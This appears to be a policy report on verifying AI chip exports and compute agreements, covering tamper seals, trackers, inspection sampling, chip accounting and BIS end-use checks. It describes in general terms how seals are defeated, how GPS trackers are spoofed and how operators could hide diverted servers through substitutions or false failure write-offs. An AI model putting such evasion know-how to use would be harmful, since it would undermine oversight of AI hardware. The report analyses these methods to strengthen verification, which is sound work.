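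A bolt seal is a steel pin that locks into a numbered cap. The international standard for freight-container seals, ISO 17712, requires the "high-security" class to withstand a pull of 10 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of one tonne. That makes a bolt seal a good lock for a cheap device, but its strength does not ensure that it reveals tampering. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, calls such devices a compromise, neither the best lock nor the best seal. Bolt seals are also poorly suited to AI servers, which mostly travel by air, often on pallets under a net. A bolt seal could protect the servers in the truck from the airport to the data centre, but only until someone unloads the first crate.

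The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material under agreements with states, has far more experience sealing individual containers. Its inspectors verified 27,900 seals in 2021. Since the 1960s they have mainly used a wire loop whose ends meet inside a small copper and brass cap. Technicians scratch a random pattern inside each cap before it leaves headquarters, and inspectors later cut the seal off and bring it back for comparison. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) notes that this process takes considerable time and money. The process would be no use at a transit hub, where a customs officer needs a result before the next flight.

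According to the IAEA, its newer seal of aluminium and polycarbonate solves this problem because inspectors can check it in place. The device that reads the seal also records who attached it, where and when. The agency planned to use the newer seal more widely from 2023 and eventually replace all the metal seals.

Fibre-optic seals replace the wire with a cable that carries light. Closing a passive seal fixes a pattern of light and dark fibres that is very hard to reproduce, and the inspector photographs the pattern. An electronic seal sends regular pulses of light around the loop and records the time if one does not return. This kind would suit a server cabinet better than a crate, because technicians can open the cabinet and the seal will record that they did.

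A random-pattern mark can be very cheap. In 2013 the security researchers Eric Michaud and Ryan Lackey recommended painting a laptop's screws with glitter nail polish and photographing them before a trip. The pattern of flecks is hard to reproduce. The Hydra seal, which the US government laboratory SRNL developed for nuclear material, also relies on photographs taken when it is applied. *Hydra Tamper Indicating Seal* (2023) describes a 12-month trial in a nuclear storage building, but SRNL had assembled every seal itself and was looking for a manufacturer.

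Experimental seals can also give false alarms. White and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories built a seal filled with coloured beads that turn black when air gets in. Of 83 prototypes, one changed colour as soon as it was exposed to ordinary air and four more did so when the researchers threaded the wire, a failure rate of 6 per cent. The beads also darkened within days at 55°C, a temperature that cargo could reach on a hot airport apron. At room temperature, some became dark enough after three or four months to look like evidence of tampering.

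### Enclosures that respond to tampering

A tamper-responding enclosure reacts to a breach without an inspector having to find it. Banks already use small security processors wrapped in a mesh of fine wires. If someone cuts or drills the mesh, its electrical properties change and the processor erases its secret keys. A battery keeps the sensors working during transport.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss a similar enclosure for AI chips that would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The enclosure would protect a secure processor that monitors what the accelerator does. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider enclosures of different sizes.

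An enclosure for an H100 has to let out up to 700 watts of heat and leave room for power and data connections, each of which is a possible way in. If the enclosure destroyed the chip when triggered, and one in 1,000 misfired in transit, a shipment of 10,000 chips would lose ten, worth about $300,000 at $30,000 each. Erasing a key instead would leave the owner with a working accelerator, and the inspector would still notice that the key was missing. Either way, authorised technicians would need a means of opening the enclosure without triggering it, which an attacker would want to steal.

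### Every seal that Los Alamos tested failed

Starting in the early 1990s, a team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to defeat seals. Defeating a seal meant opening it and then restoring or replacing it so that the usual inspection would not reveal the tampering, so just cutting it off was not enough.

*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, by Johnston and Garcia, reports that by 1996 the team had defeated all 94 seal designs it had studied, including ten bolt seals, two passive fibre-optic seals and three electronic ones. The attacks took 4.3 minutes on average, and the slowest took just over two hours. A decade later the team had defeated all 244 designs it had studied, 46 of which were in use for nuclear safeguards. The average time was now 1.4 minutes and the median 43 seconds. An inspector needs about ten minutes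 to get a boxed server out far enough to read its label, so a typical seal would add little to the time a thief needs.

Expensive seals did hardly any better than cheap ones, with each extra dollar adding about 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal. Johnston also found that inspectors of electronic seals tended to trust the electronic reading even when the seal had obvious physical damage.

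These times are for one practised person and don't include learning the attack. The team also didn't choose its seals at random, and it tested them before the IAEA introduced its field-verifiable seal. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* isn't independent confirmation, because Johnston later moved to Argonne and it reports the same 244 designs. But the designs were varied enough that it is unwise to assume a seal is secure because it is expensive or electronic.

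### The result depends on the examination

A quick check of a seal's number may miss tampering that a closer examination would find. The Los Alamos team graded its attacks by the most thorough examination each could survive: the usual inspection, a careful look at the outside, a careful look inside the opened seal, or a full forensic analysis. In *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston and Garcia put about 15 per cent of 289 successful attacks in the last group, meaning the team knew of no method that would reveal them. Some examination could have detected the other 85 per cent, or about 245 attacks, though it might have required a laboratory.

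We know much less about how often real inspectors would find that evidence. The organisations that commissioned the studies rarely paid for blind tests, in which inspectors don't know which seals have been attacked. In one small trial, Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference to pick out food and medicine packages that a student had opened. The experts did no better than chance. Consumer packaging is easier to defeat than a nuclear seal, but the experts knew some packages had been opened, and a busy customs officer wouldn't know that.

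Most of the weaknesses have cheap remedies. Johnston estimated that simple measures would counter about 60 per cent of the attacks, often by changing how people install and check the seal. These measures include giving inspectors a genuine seal for comparison and destroying used seals, because counterfeiters can use the parts. Yet Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) found in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* that users almost never made such changes.

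An inspector also has to decide how readily to suspect a seal. Suppose 1,000 crates arrive with one server in each, and thieves have opened five. An inspector who recognises 80 per cent of the attacked seals and wrongly suspects 2 per cent of the others would raise four correct alarms and about 20 false ones. Retesting those 24 servers would take a two-person team about 26 hours, compared with 1,080 hours for the whole shipment. Since checking a false alarm takes about an hour and a missed server may be worth $300,000, it makes sense to retest whenever there is doubt. But if the thieves are as good as the Los Alamos team and the inspector makes only the usual check, all five servers could go undetected. The inspector should therefore also open some crates whose seals look perfect.

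### A seal with a secret to lose

Johnston argues that ordinary seals have a basic design flaw because they must preserve evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the evidence or fit a fresh copy of the seal. His team's alternative stores a secret known only to the inspectors and erases it when the container opens. An intruder can't restore the secret, and has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of guessing it if it is four bytes long.

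One prototype, called the Time Trap, cost less than $8 in parts. It sits inside the container and, when someone opens the container, displays the time and a code for that minute, then erases the information needed to calculate future codes. The person who opened the container reports the time and code to headquarters, which can check whether they match. This also exposes an inspector who falsely claims to have opened one. But most of the evidence for these seals comes from their inventors, and they would need the same hostile testing as other seals.

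Such seals might be more useful between rival states than at an airport. In *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) point out that treaty inspectors often have to watch while the host country's staff attach the seal. A skilled host could leave the seal partly open or swap it for another. One precaution is to bring several seals and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take home to examine.

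### Trackers in the packaging

Unlike a seal, which provides information only when someone examines it, a tracker can reveal a diversion while it is happening. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they thought might go to China illegally. The Nation Thailand's version of the report, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), attributes this to two people with direct knowledge of the practice. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) reports that the trackers were used only in selected shipments under investigation, to build cases against smugglers.

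American investigators had used trackers for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts. Five people in the server business told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessDay, that they knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro, usually hidden in the packaging. They didn't know who had installed the trackers or where, and Reuters couldn't establish how often investigators used them. Some trackers were inside the servers, according to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025).

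The tracker's location matters a great deal. Suppose smugglers unpack 100 servers in a Malaysian warehouse, send them to China in plain boxes and leave the original cartons behind. Trackers in the cartons would keep reporting the Malaysian address. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case describe almost exactly this arrangement, with labels moved to replica servers that stayed behind. Carton trackers therefore provide good evidence of diversion if they turn up in Shenzhen, but only weak evidence that the servers are still in Malaysia if they stay there.

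A tracker inside the server is harder to separate from the cargo, but the metal case can block its signals. Worried buyers would also use an X-ray to look for this kind of added component, and finding one in a legitimate shipment would give them more reason to distrust the inspection. Smugglers already know to search for trackers. Reuters cited a court filing in which one alleged smuggler warned another to look carefully for one.

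The reported position may also be false. In 2005 Johnston and colleagues wrote that they had spoofed civilian GPS receivers with commercially available equipment, because the signals carried no proof of their origin. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered authenticated civilian signals since 2025, but these help only if the tracker can use them. A smuggler can also block the signal, and a loss of contact is hard to interpret because a tracker in an aircraft's hold may be out of contact for hours anyway. But trackers work while the server is off, unlike methods that locate a chip by timing its replies over a network.

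### Opening a sealed server for repair

A seal on the carton lasts only until workers unpack the server to install it. A seal on the server's case can last longer, but not for the machine's whole life, because workers have to open the case to replace failed parts.

Operators seldom publish how often they open their servers, but Meta's 2024 account of training its Llama 3 model allows a rough estimate. Meta used 16,384 H100s, or 2,048 eight-chip servers. In 54 days it had 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed 58.7 per cent of them, about 246, to the H100s. At that rate, each server would have about 0.8 such faults a year. Many faults need only a restart. If between a tenth and a half of them required opening the case, technicians would do so about 8 to 41 times a year for every 100 servers.

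If faults occur at random at those rates, between 30 and 78 per cent of the servers would still have their first seal after three years. The true share could be higher because some machines fail repeatedly while others run without trouble, or lower because the estimate leaves out upgrades and faults in other parts.

An inspector could place the seal closer to the accelerators by marking the screws that hold their shared board in place. A technician could then replace a fan or a network card without disturbing the mark, but replacing an accelerator would break it. The mark wouldn't reveal a component added elsewhere in the server.

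After an unsupervised repair, the old seal is no longer evidence of the server's condition. Signed replies can show whether the same accelerators are still there and which ones are new, but an inspector has to examine the boards again to find an added component. If an inspector watches the repair and applies a new seal, the earlier results remain useful for every part the technician didn't replace.

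Requiring an inspector to supervise repairs would delay them but might reduce a data centre's capacity only slightly. Suppose a centre has 1,000 servers and technicians need to open 200 a year. If each repair waits for an inspector's monthly visit, the average delay is about half a month, and the centre loses about 8 server-years of work annually, or 0.8 per cent of its capacity. With electronic seals, technicians could make repairs immediately, and the inspector could compare the recorded openings with the repair log at the next visit. The inspector would still need to retest the roughly 17 servers opened each month, because a technician replacing a fan could also remove an accelerator.

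## Deciding how many units to check and keeping the accounts

Few inspectorates could spend 1,080 hours fully testing a delivery of 1,000 servers, so inspectors would check a random sample and work out how likely the sample is to include a false unit. The IAEA does this with containers of nuclear material. Statisticians call the method attribute sampling because each check answers a yes-or-no question, in this case whether the server is what its label says.

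### How many servers to open

Suppose a warehouse holds *N* servers, *d* of them dummies, and an inspector picks *n* at random. The formula in the IAEA's safeguards glossary follows in four steps:

1. Each dummy has a chance of *n*/*N* of landing in the sample, and so a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of it.
2. The inspector misses the fraud only if all *d* dummies stay out. The chance of that is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵈ.
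3. The inspector chooses the largest chance of a miss that is acceptable, β, and sets (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵈ = β.
4. Taking the *d*th root of both sides and rearranging gives *n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)), rounded up to a whole number.

The formula in step 2 is approximate and gives slightly too many checks. Once one dummy has stayed out of the sample, slightly fewer places remain outside it for the others, so the true chance of a miss is a little lower than the formula gives. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards. With 50 dummies among 1,000 servers and a 5 per cent chance of a miss, the exact calculation gives 57 checks and the formula gives 59.

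The table shows how many of 1,000 servers an inspector has to check. The detection probability is 1 − β. The IAEA commonly uses the first three probability levels, which it calls low, medium and high.

| Dummies among 1,000 servers | 20% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection | 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 14 | 46 | 59 |
| 10 | 23 | 67 | 206 | 259 |
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 900 | 950 |

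Sampling is good at finding large frauds but often misses small ones. If all 59 sampled servers pass, the inspector can be fairly confident that the warehouse holds fewer than 50 dummies. It could easily hold ten, though, because a sample that size would miss all ten about 54 per cent of the time.

The size of the stock has little effect on the number of checks needed if the share of dummies stays the same. If 5 per cent of the servers are dummies, an inspector needs 59 checks for a stock of 1,000 and 60 for a stock of 100,000. If the larger stock contains only 50 dummies, the same number as the smaller one, the inspector needs 5,816 checks.

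All of this depends on the inspector choosing the units at random from a complete list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests one way to do this, in which inspectors name a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers and the operator must then provide access to them.

### When the check itself can fail

So far, the inspector has recognised every dummy in the sample. If a check recognises a dummy with probability *q*, each dummy's chance of escaping rises to 1 − *qn*/*N*, and the sample has to grow to

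*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)) / *q*.

A check that detects a dummy only half the time therefore doubles the sample needed. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy among 1,000 servers, inspectors need about 117 checks if there are 50 dummies and 518 if there are ten. If there are four or fewer, even checking every server would not give a 95 per cent chance.

Doubling the sample helps only if each check is an independent chance to detect a dummy. Inspectors might miss half the dummies because they are tired or the light is bad, and then more checks will help. But if all the dummies share a design that fools the inspector's test, the inspector will probably miss all of them. If two designs are equally likely and the inspector can recognise only one, the chance of success is at most 50 per cent, however many servers are in the sample.

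Reading labels is the extreme case. If the owner has moved the genuine labels to the dummies, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, *q* is zero and no sample is large enough to find the dummies. Switching on 59 servers, which takes about 59 hours, is better than reading 1,000 labels.

### How a cheat would respond

The formula also assumes that all units are equally valuable. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* considers an operator who empties as few containers as possible to obtain a given amount of nuclear material, because a few emptied containers are harder to find than many. The owner of a mixed stock of chips could do the same.

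Suppose 100 of 1,000 eight-chip servers contain B200s, worth about 20 H100-equivalents per server, and the other 900 contain A100s, worth about 2.7. The average server is worth 4.4. An inspector who wants to detect the loss of 200 H100-equivalents would divide 200 by 4.4, expect at least 46 dummies and check 64 servers. But the owner could divert that much by replacing only ten B200 servers, and the inspector's sample would include at least one of the ten dummies only about 48 per cent of the time.

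The IAEA avoids this by sorting similar items into groups, called strata, and sampling each group separately. Here, the inspector would check 26 of the B200 servers and 36 of the A100 servers. That is 62 checks instead of 64, and it restores the 95 per cent chance of detection whichever servers the owner takes.

An owner could also remove one accelerator from each server and leave the other seven running. The server would still start, so an inspector who checked only that would pass it. To detect the removal, the inspector has to get a signed reply from all eight accelerators.

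### False alarms

Genuine servers can fail a check too, perhaps because a part came loose on the journey, so an inspector who tests a large sample will very likely have to question an honest owner about a failure. If 1 per cent of genuine servers don't start, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 45 per cent in a sample of 59 and 93 per cent in a sample of 259.

The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability of its statistical tests at around 1 per cent, to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. To keep the risk that low across 59 servers, a check could wrongly fail a genuine server only about once in 5,900 times. Switching a server on isn't that reliable a test, so inspectors need a second one for any server that fails. The obvious choice is to open the lid and look for the H100 boards, which are there even if the server is broken.

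Excusing a single failure as bad luck weakens the inspection, because inspectors would then need to find at least two of the 50 dummies. They would have to check 90 servers instead of 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of doing so.

Once inspectors confirm a dummy, they need to know how many more there are, and the first sample gives only a rough estimate. Three dummies among 59 sampled servers would suggest about 50 in the whole warehouse, but the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 140. The IAEA then calculates a follow-up sample. In a chip warehouse, it would probably be simplest to hold the whole shipment and test everything.

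### What the IAEA tries to detect

To use the formula, inspectors need a value for *d*, which depends on how large a loss they want to detect. For nuclear material, the IAEA starts from the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If a store has 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, a thief has to empty four to get a significant quantity. Inspectors who want a 90 per cent chance of detecting that loss would check 44 containers.

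The IAEA also has to decide how soon it needs to detect missing material. It bases this on conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium in used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors therefore need to check plutonium metal much more often than low-enriched uranium.

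The choice of detection probability is partly political. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, applies a rule from inspection theory: a rational evader cheats only if the chance of being caught is less than gain/(gain + penalty). If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is 19 times the penalty, inspectors need a 95 per cent chance. A government that expects a forbidden AI system to give it a decisive advantage may value the gain so highly that sampling alone may not deter it.

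### A significant quantity for chips

No inspectorate has set an equivalent for accelerators, and it is harder to define than for plutonium. Making a weapon uses up the plutonium, and waiting longer doesn't make up for a shortage. But half as many chips can do the same calculation in twice the time. The number of missing chips that matters therefore depends on what an agreement forbids and how long a cheat can keep running them.

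*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and verification. Four set limits on how many operations a developer may use to train one model, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Parshall estimates that a secret training run could usefully last about two years if an agreement has slowed AI research, or 4.5 months at today's pace, before a later run with better hardware and methods would overtake it. In two years, about 20,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁷ operations, so 200 could carry out 10²⁵ and 20 could carry out 10²⁴, if memory weren't a constraint.

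The next table applies these figures to an imaginary country with one million H100s in 125,000 eight-chip servers. The last three columns show how many servers inspectors would have to check.

| Limit on one training run, in operations | H100s needed to reach it in two years | Servers a cheat must take | 50% detection | 90% detection | 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 20,000 | 2,500 | 35 | 116 | 150 |
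| 10²⁵ | 200 | 25 | 3,400 | 11,000 | 14,100 |
| 10²⁴ | 20 | 3 | 25,800 | 67,000 | 79,000 |

At the 95 per cent level, a two-person team could finish the checks in the first row in about 160 hours, while those in the last row would occupy more than 50 teams for a year. The limit affects the workload far more than the detection probability does. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) covers any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Detecting the loss of 17 H100s would again mean looking for three servers among 125,000.

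Inspectors can't safely ignore small data centres to save work. Scher and Thiergart note that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might train a large model together, and Harack and colleagues assume that training this way will be only slightly less efficient. If inspectors sample the same share of servers everywhere, their chance of detecting missing servers is the same whether those servers all come from one site or from 25, but if they exempt small sites, a cheat will take the servers from there.

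Shortening the deadline from two years to 4.5 months may not add much work. To reach a limit of 10²⁵ operations in 4.5 months, a cheat would need about 1,080 chips instead of 200, and the larger theft is easier to find. Inspectors would have to check about 7,300 servers a year, compared with 7,000 for the two-year deadline. The work grows more than fivefold only if inspectors still aim to find 200 missing chips in the shorter time.

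*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives an early estimate of the staff this would take. It assumes that chips regularly log what they are training, so inspecting one chip from a forbidden run could expose the whole run. With ten million chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 chip checks a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. At 1,000 checks per inspector a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

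The world's stock of advanced AI chips has since outgrown that assumption. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million, which would raise Shavit's estimate to about 470 inspectors. The workload also rises steeply for smaller training runs. Inspectors would need to make 2.4 million checks a year among ten million H100s to catch a run the size of the one for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

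### Balancing the books

A sample can show that the listed machines are real, but inspectors also need to know whether the list is right. For this, the IAEA uses material accounting, which works much like a shop's stocktaking. An operator starts with the last physical count, adds everything that has arrived, subtracts everything that has left and compares the result with a new count:

unaccounted for = (opening count + receipts − shipments and retirements) − closing count.

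Consider a data centre that starts the year with 10,000 accelerators. Some will fail, though there is little public evidence on how many. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, the data centre would lose 45 accelerators. Suppose it returns 40 to the maker for replacement and scraps the other five. It also buys 60 eight-chip servers and sells ten.

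| Entry | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Opening count | 10,000 |
| New servers received | + 480 |
| Replacements received from the maker | + 40 |
| Failed units returned to the maker | − 40 |
| Servers sold | − 80 |
| Failed units scrapped | − 5 |
| Stock according to the books | 10,395 |
| Closing count | 10,387 |
| Unaccounted for | 8 |

If a count finds eight fewer accelerators than the books list, the shortfall is probably one server. It may be in a delivery truck, or somebody may have recorded a sale late. For countable items, the IAEA expects the books and the count to match exactly and treats any difference as a problem to investigate. Investigating is easier with chips than with most goods, because the operator can compare the identifiers in the books with those in the building and find out which eight are missing.

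Comparing identifiers also reveals substitutions that don't change the total. If the operator had secretly sold eight H200s and replaced them with eight old A100s, the count would still be correct.

### False write-offs

An operator can divert chips without leaving a gap in the accounts by reporting them as broken. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners", where MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". They include unchecked discards and losses, which an operator can adjust until the books balance.

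Suppose the data centre reports 55 failures in a year instead of 45 and sells the ten extra accelerators. This wouldn't look suspicious, because an honest site with an average of 45 failures would often have anywhere between 32 and 58 by chance. But if 100 data centres of the same size did this, they would divert 1,000 accelerators a year, five times the 200 that could carry out a run of 10²⁵ operations in two years.

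Adding up the reports from all 100 sites makes the pattern easier to see. Honest operators would report about 4,500 failures in total, and chance would rarely change that by more than about 130, so an extra 1,000 would stand out. But inspectors would have to know the true failure rate to interpret the extra failures. A rate of 0.45 per cent among 1,056 chips is about five replacements a year, which is too few to distinguish that rate from 0.55 per cent. If the true rate were 0.55 per cent, honest operators would also report an extra 1,000 failures.

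Checking the failed chips themselves is safer. The IAEA matches each reported shipment of nuclear material with a receipt at the other end, and an inspector could do the same with the 40 accelerators that went back to the maker. The maker also has reason to check returns carefully, since it doesn't want to replace chips that never failed. The five scrapped units are harder to verify because only the operator has a record of them. An agreement could require operators to return every failed chip, or to keep it until an inspector can watch it being destroyed.

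Even then, an operator could use a dead accelerator as a convincing dummy. A dead chip can't sign a reply, so the inspector may have only its printed markings to identify it, and the operator could copy those onto a worn-out chip bought for scrap. The maker's laboratory might still be able to read the identifier fused into the silicon, but this would take longer, and inspectors would have to trust the maker.

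Matching records across thousands of companies would require a chip registry, a shared record of every chip's identity, owner and declared location. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security set one up, though they note that it could cover re-exports only if foreign companies and governments cooperated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests tracking each chip from the factory to its destruction, and compares this to nuclear accounting. New chips would be fairly easy to register because so few factories make advanced chips.

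Existing chips are harder to account for than new ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China in general, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. A registry that opened tomorrow would start out missing between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips, and its accounts could balance every year afterwards without ever including them.

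### Chips compared with uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and the quantity of either limits what its owner can do. Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material because the accelerators in a server can be counted exactly. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant moves through pipes and tanks as a liquid, and the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent when it balances the accounts. For a plant that handles 800 kilograms a year, that is 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity.

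Undeclared uranium and plutonium are easier to find than undeclared chips. They give off radiation that inspectors can measure through a container, and tiny particles left on surfaces can reveal past work with them. A chip in storage gives off nothing that inspectors can measure. A running chip uses electricity and produces heat, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot only sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Equipment for 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

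Parshall is more optimistic about electricity records. A site with 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Parshall argues that a utility could usually spot this if the site had its own meter. A cheat could hide the site behind the meter of a large factory or office, but inspectors could then visit possible hosts at random. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, spread over about 130 sites among 235,000 possible hosts, roughly 2,650 visits a year would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years. This assumes that inspectors recognise every hidden site they visit and that the government trusts the meters. A government policing its own territory could reasonably trust them, but a rival state would have less reason to.

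Chips also age differently from plutonium. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its atoms, so 8 kilograms will remain a significant quantity for as long as any agreement lasts. An accelerator loses its market value within years, because newer ones do more work for the same money. Old stolen chips are therefore less attractive, but they can still do harm because training methods improve too. Parshall uses an estimate that these methods currently become about three times as efficient each year. After three years at that rate, seven or eight chips could do what takes 200 today. If an agreement slowed the improvement to 50 per cent a year, it would take about 59. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their significant quantity and check a larger sample each time.

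The largest difference is that an owner can misuse a chip without moving it. A state making a weapon from safeguarded uranium has to move the uranium, which leaves a gap in the accounts, but a remote customer can misuse an accelerator while it stays in its declared rack. To detect this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes "compute accounting", in which inspectors estimate how much computing a site has done and compare it with the work the owner has declared. The accounts would then include hours of use as well as chips.

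These accounts would be much less exact than a count. A data centre with 10,000 accelerators has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If inspectors could account for 98 per cent of them, the remaining 2 per cent would equal 200 accelerators running all year. Over two years, that much computing would be enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations, and inspectors counting the accelerators would still find all 10,000 in their racks.

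## Checking the chips after delivery

An inspection in transit can't confirm where servers will end up or who will use them. To find out, someone has to visit the buyer after delivery.

### How American officials check buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-licence check, an officer visits the proposed buyer while the bureau is still considering the export application, to find out whether the company exists, does the business it claims to do and has a believable need for the goods. For an order of 1,000 AI servers, the officer would want to see a data centre with enough electricity and floor space, or at least a lease for one. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits after delivery, asks to see the goods, compares them with the export documents and asks where any missing ones went.

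Export control officers, BIS agents posted to American embassies and consulates, make many of these visits. Embassy trade staff and agents on short trips from the United States make others. In recent years BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers worldwide, and CNAS reported that one covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress has since raised the bureau's yearly budget from $191 million to about $235 million, so BIS may now have more officers.

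BIS reported about 1,500 end-use checks in the 2023 financial year, covering every kind of controlled product from machine tools to chemicals. It handles about 38,000 licence applications a year, so the checks covered at most 4 per cent of applications, and the true share was lower because some checks concern goods that needed no licence.

A check fails if the buyer can't account for the goods, the officer can't confirm that the company is genuine, or the host government prevents the visit. BIS can then put the company on its Unverified List. Exporters can't use licence exemptions to supply a listed company, and before sending it goods that need no licence, they must get a signed statement from it about how it will use them. The Entity List is harsher because suppliers need a licence for whatever goods the listing covers, often everything under US export controls, and BIS usually refuses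 to grant one.

The bureau can also reject a pending application or send a supplier an "is informed" letter. This letter formally notifies the supplier that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

Few public figures show how many checks fail, and BIS doesn't appear to have published any for AI chips. A failure rate would be hard to interpret because the bureau tends to visit buyers it already distrusts. If 15 per cent of its checks failed, the share of all buyers who divert goods could be far smaller.

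The most detailed public audit dates from 2004, when the Government Accountability Office found that officials had made post-shipment checks on only about 6 per cent of recent licences for "countries of concern", such as China. Officials often didn't check whether buyers were obeying the licence conditions, and many lacked the technical training to tell. An officer with no training in AI hardware would have the same trouble inspecting a warehouse of servers, and might accept a dummy with a convincing label.

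### Permission to visit

An American officer needs a foreign buyer's consent to visit, and often the host government's too. In 2004 the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on a procedure for visits in China. BIS sends a request to the ministry, which arranges the visit and sends its own officials along, so the buyer knows that an inspector is coming.

By October 2022, BIS had been unable to complete a check in China for more than two years, so it set deadlines. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS begins adding the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a visit, BIS begins moving the company to the Entity List. BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy. Visits in China then resumed, and by mid-December BIS had removed about 25 Chinese organisations from the list. Russia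 kept blocking visits, and BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List.

The deadline probably worked in China because the companies wanted to keep buying American goods. It is a weaker threat to a front company, whose owners can close it and register another. It is also slow, because a government that uses both periods gives the buyer four months, enough time to move the servers.

### The Megaspeed case

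Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has kept most of its machines in other companies' data centres. In a letter that cites press reports, Senator Tom Cotton called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese government-owned company, and described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, later told House investigators that Megaspeed had raised no "red flags" when Nvidia reviewed it as a customer. Megaspeed had no revenue at the time of the review and its ownership was unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026).

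An officer making a pre-licence check would look for problems like these. But the licence requirement for Malaysia didn't begin until November 2026, so there was no application to prompt a visit.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). Cotton wrote that American officials also visited a Malaysian data centre, apparently that year, and found export-controlled chips still in their boxes. The chips might have been meant for installation or for a buyer in China.

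In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The joint statement does not give the number of chips they saw. According to the statement, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month.

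Megaspeed imported more than $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, according to Senator Cotton's office, and at least 136,000 chips, according to the press count that Epoch AI used. That works out to about $34,000 a chip.

In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays findings from Bloomberg that cast doubt on this. Nvidia had given American officials a count of the chips Megaspeed bought through server makers that was 50,000 too low. In December, Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it didn't say how many chips it had found. Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

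Epoch AI also reported a gap of 50,000 chips, but described the lower figure as an inventory of Megaspeed's sites, whereas Stanciuc describes it as a count of sales. If Nvidia's sales list was missing 50,000 chips, its staff could have found every chip on the list and still overlooked more than a third of what Megaspeed imported.

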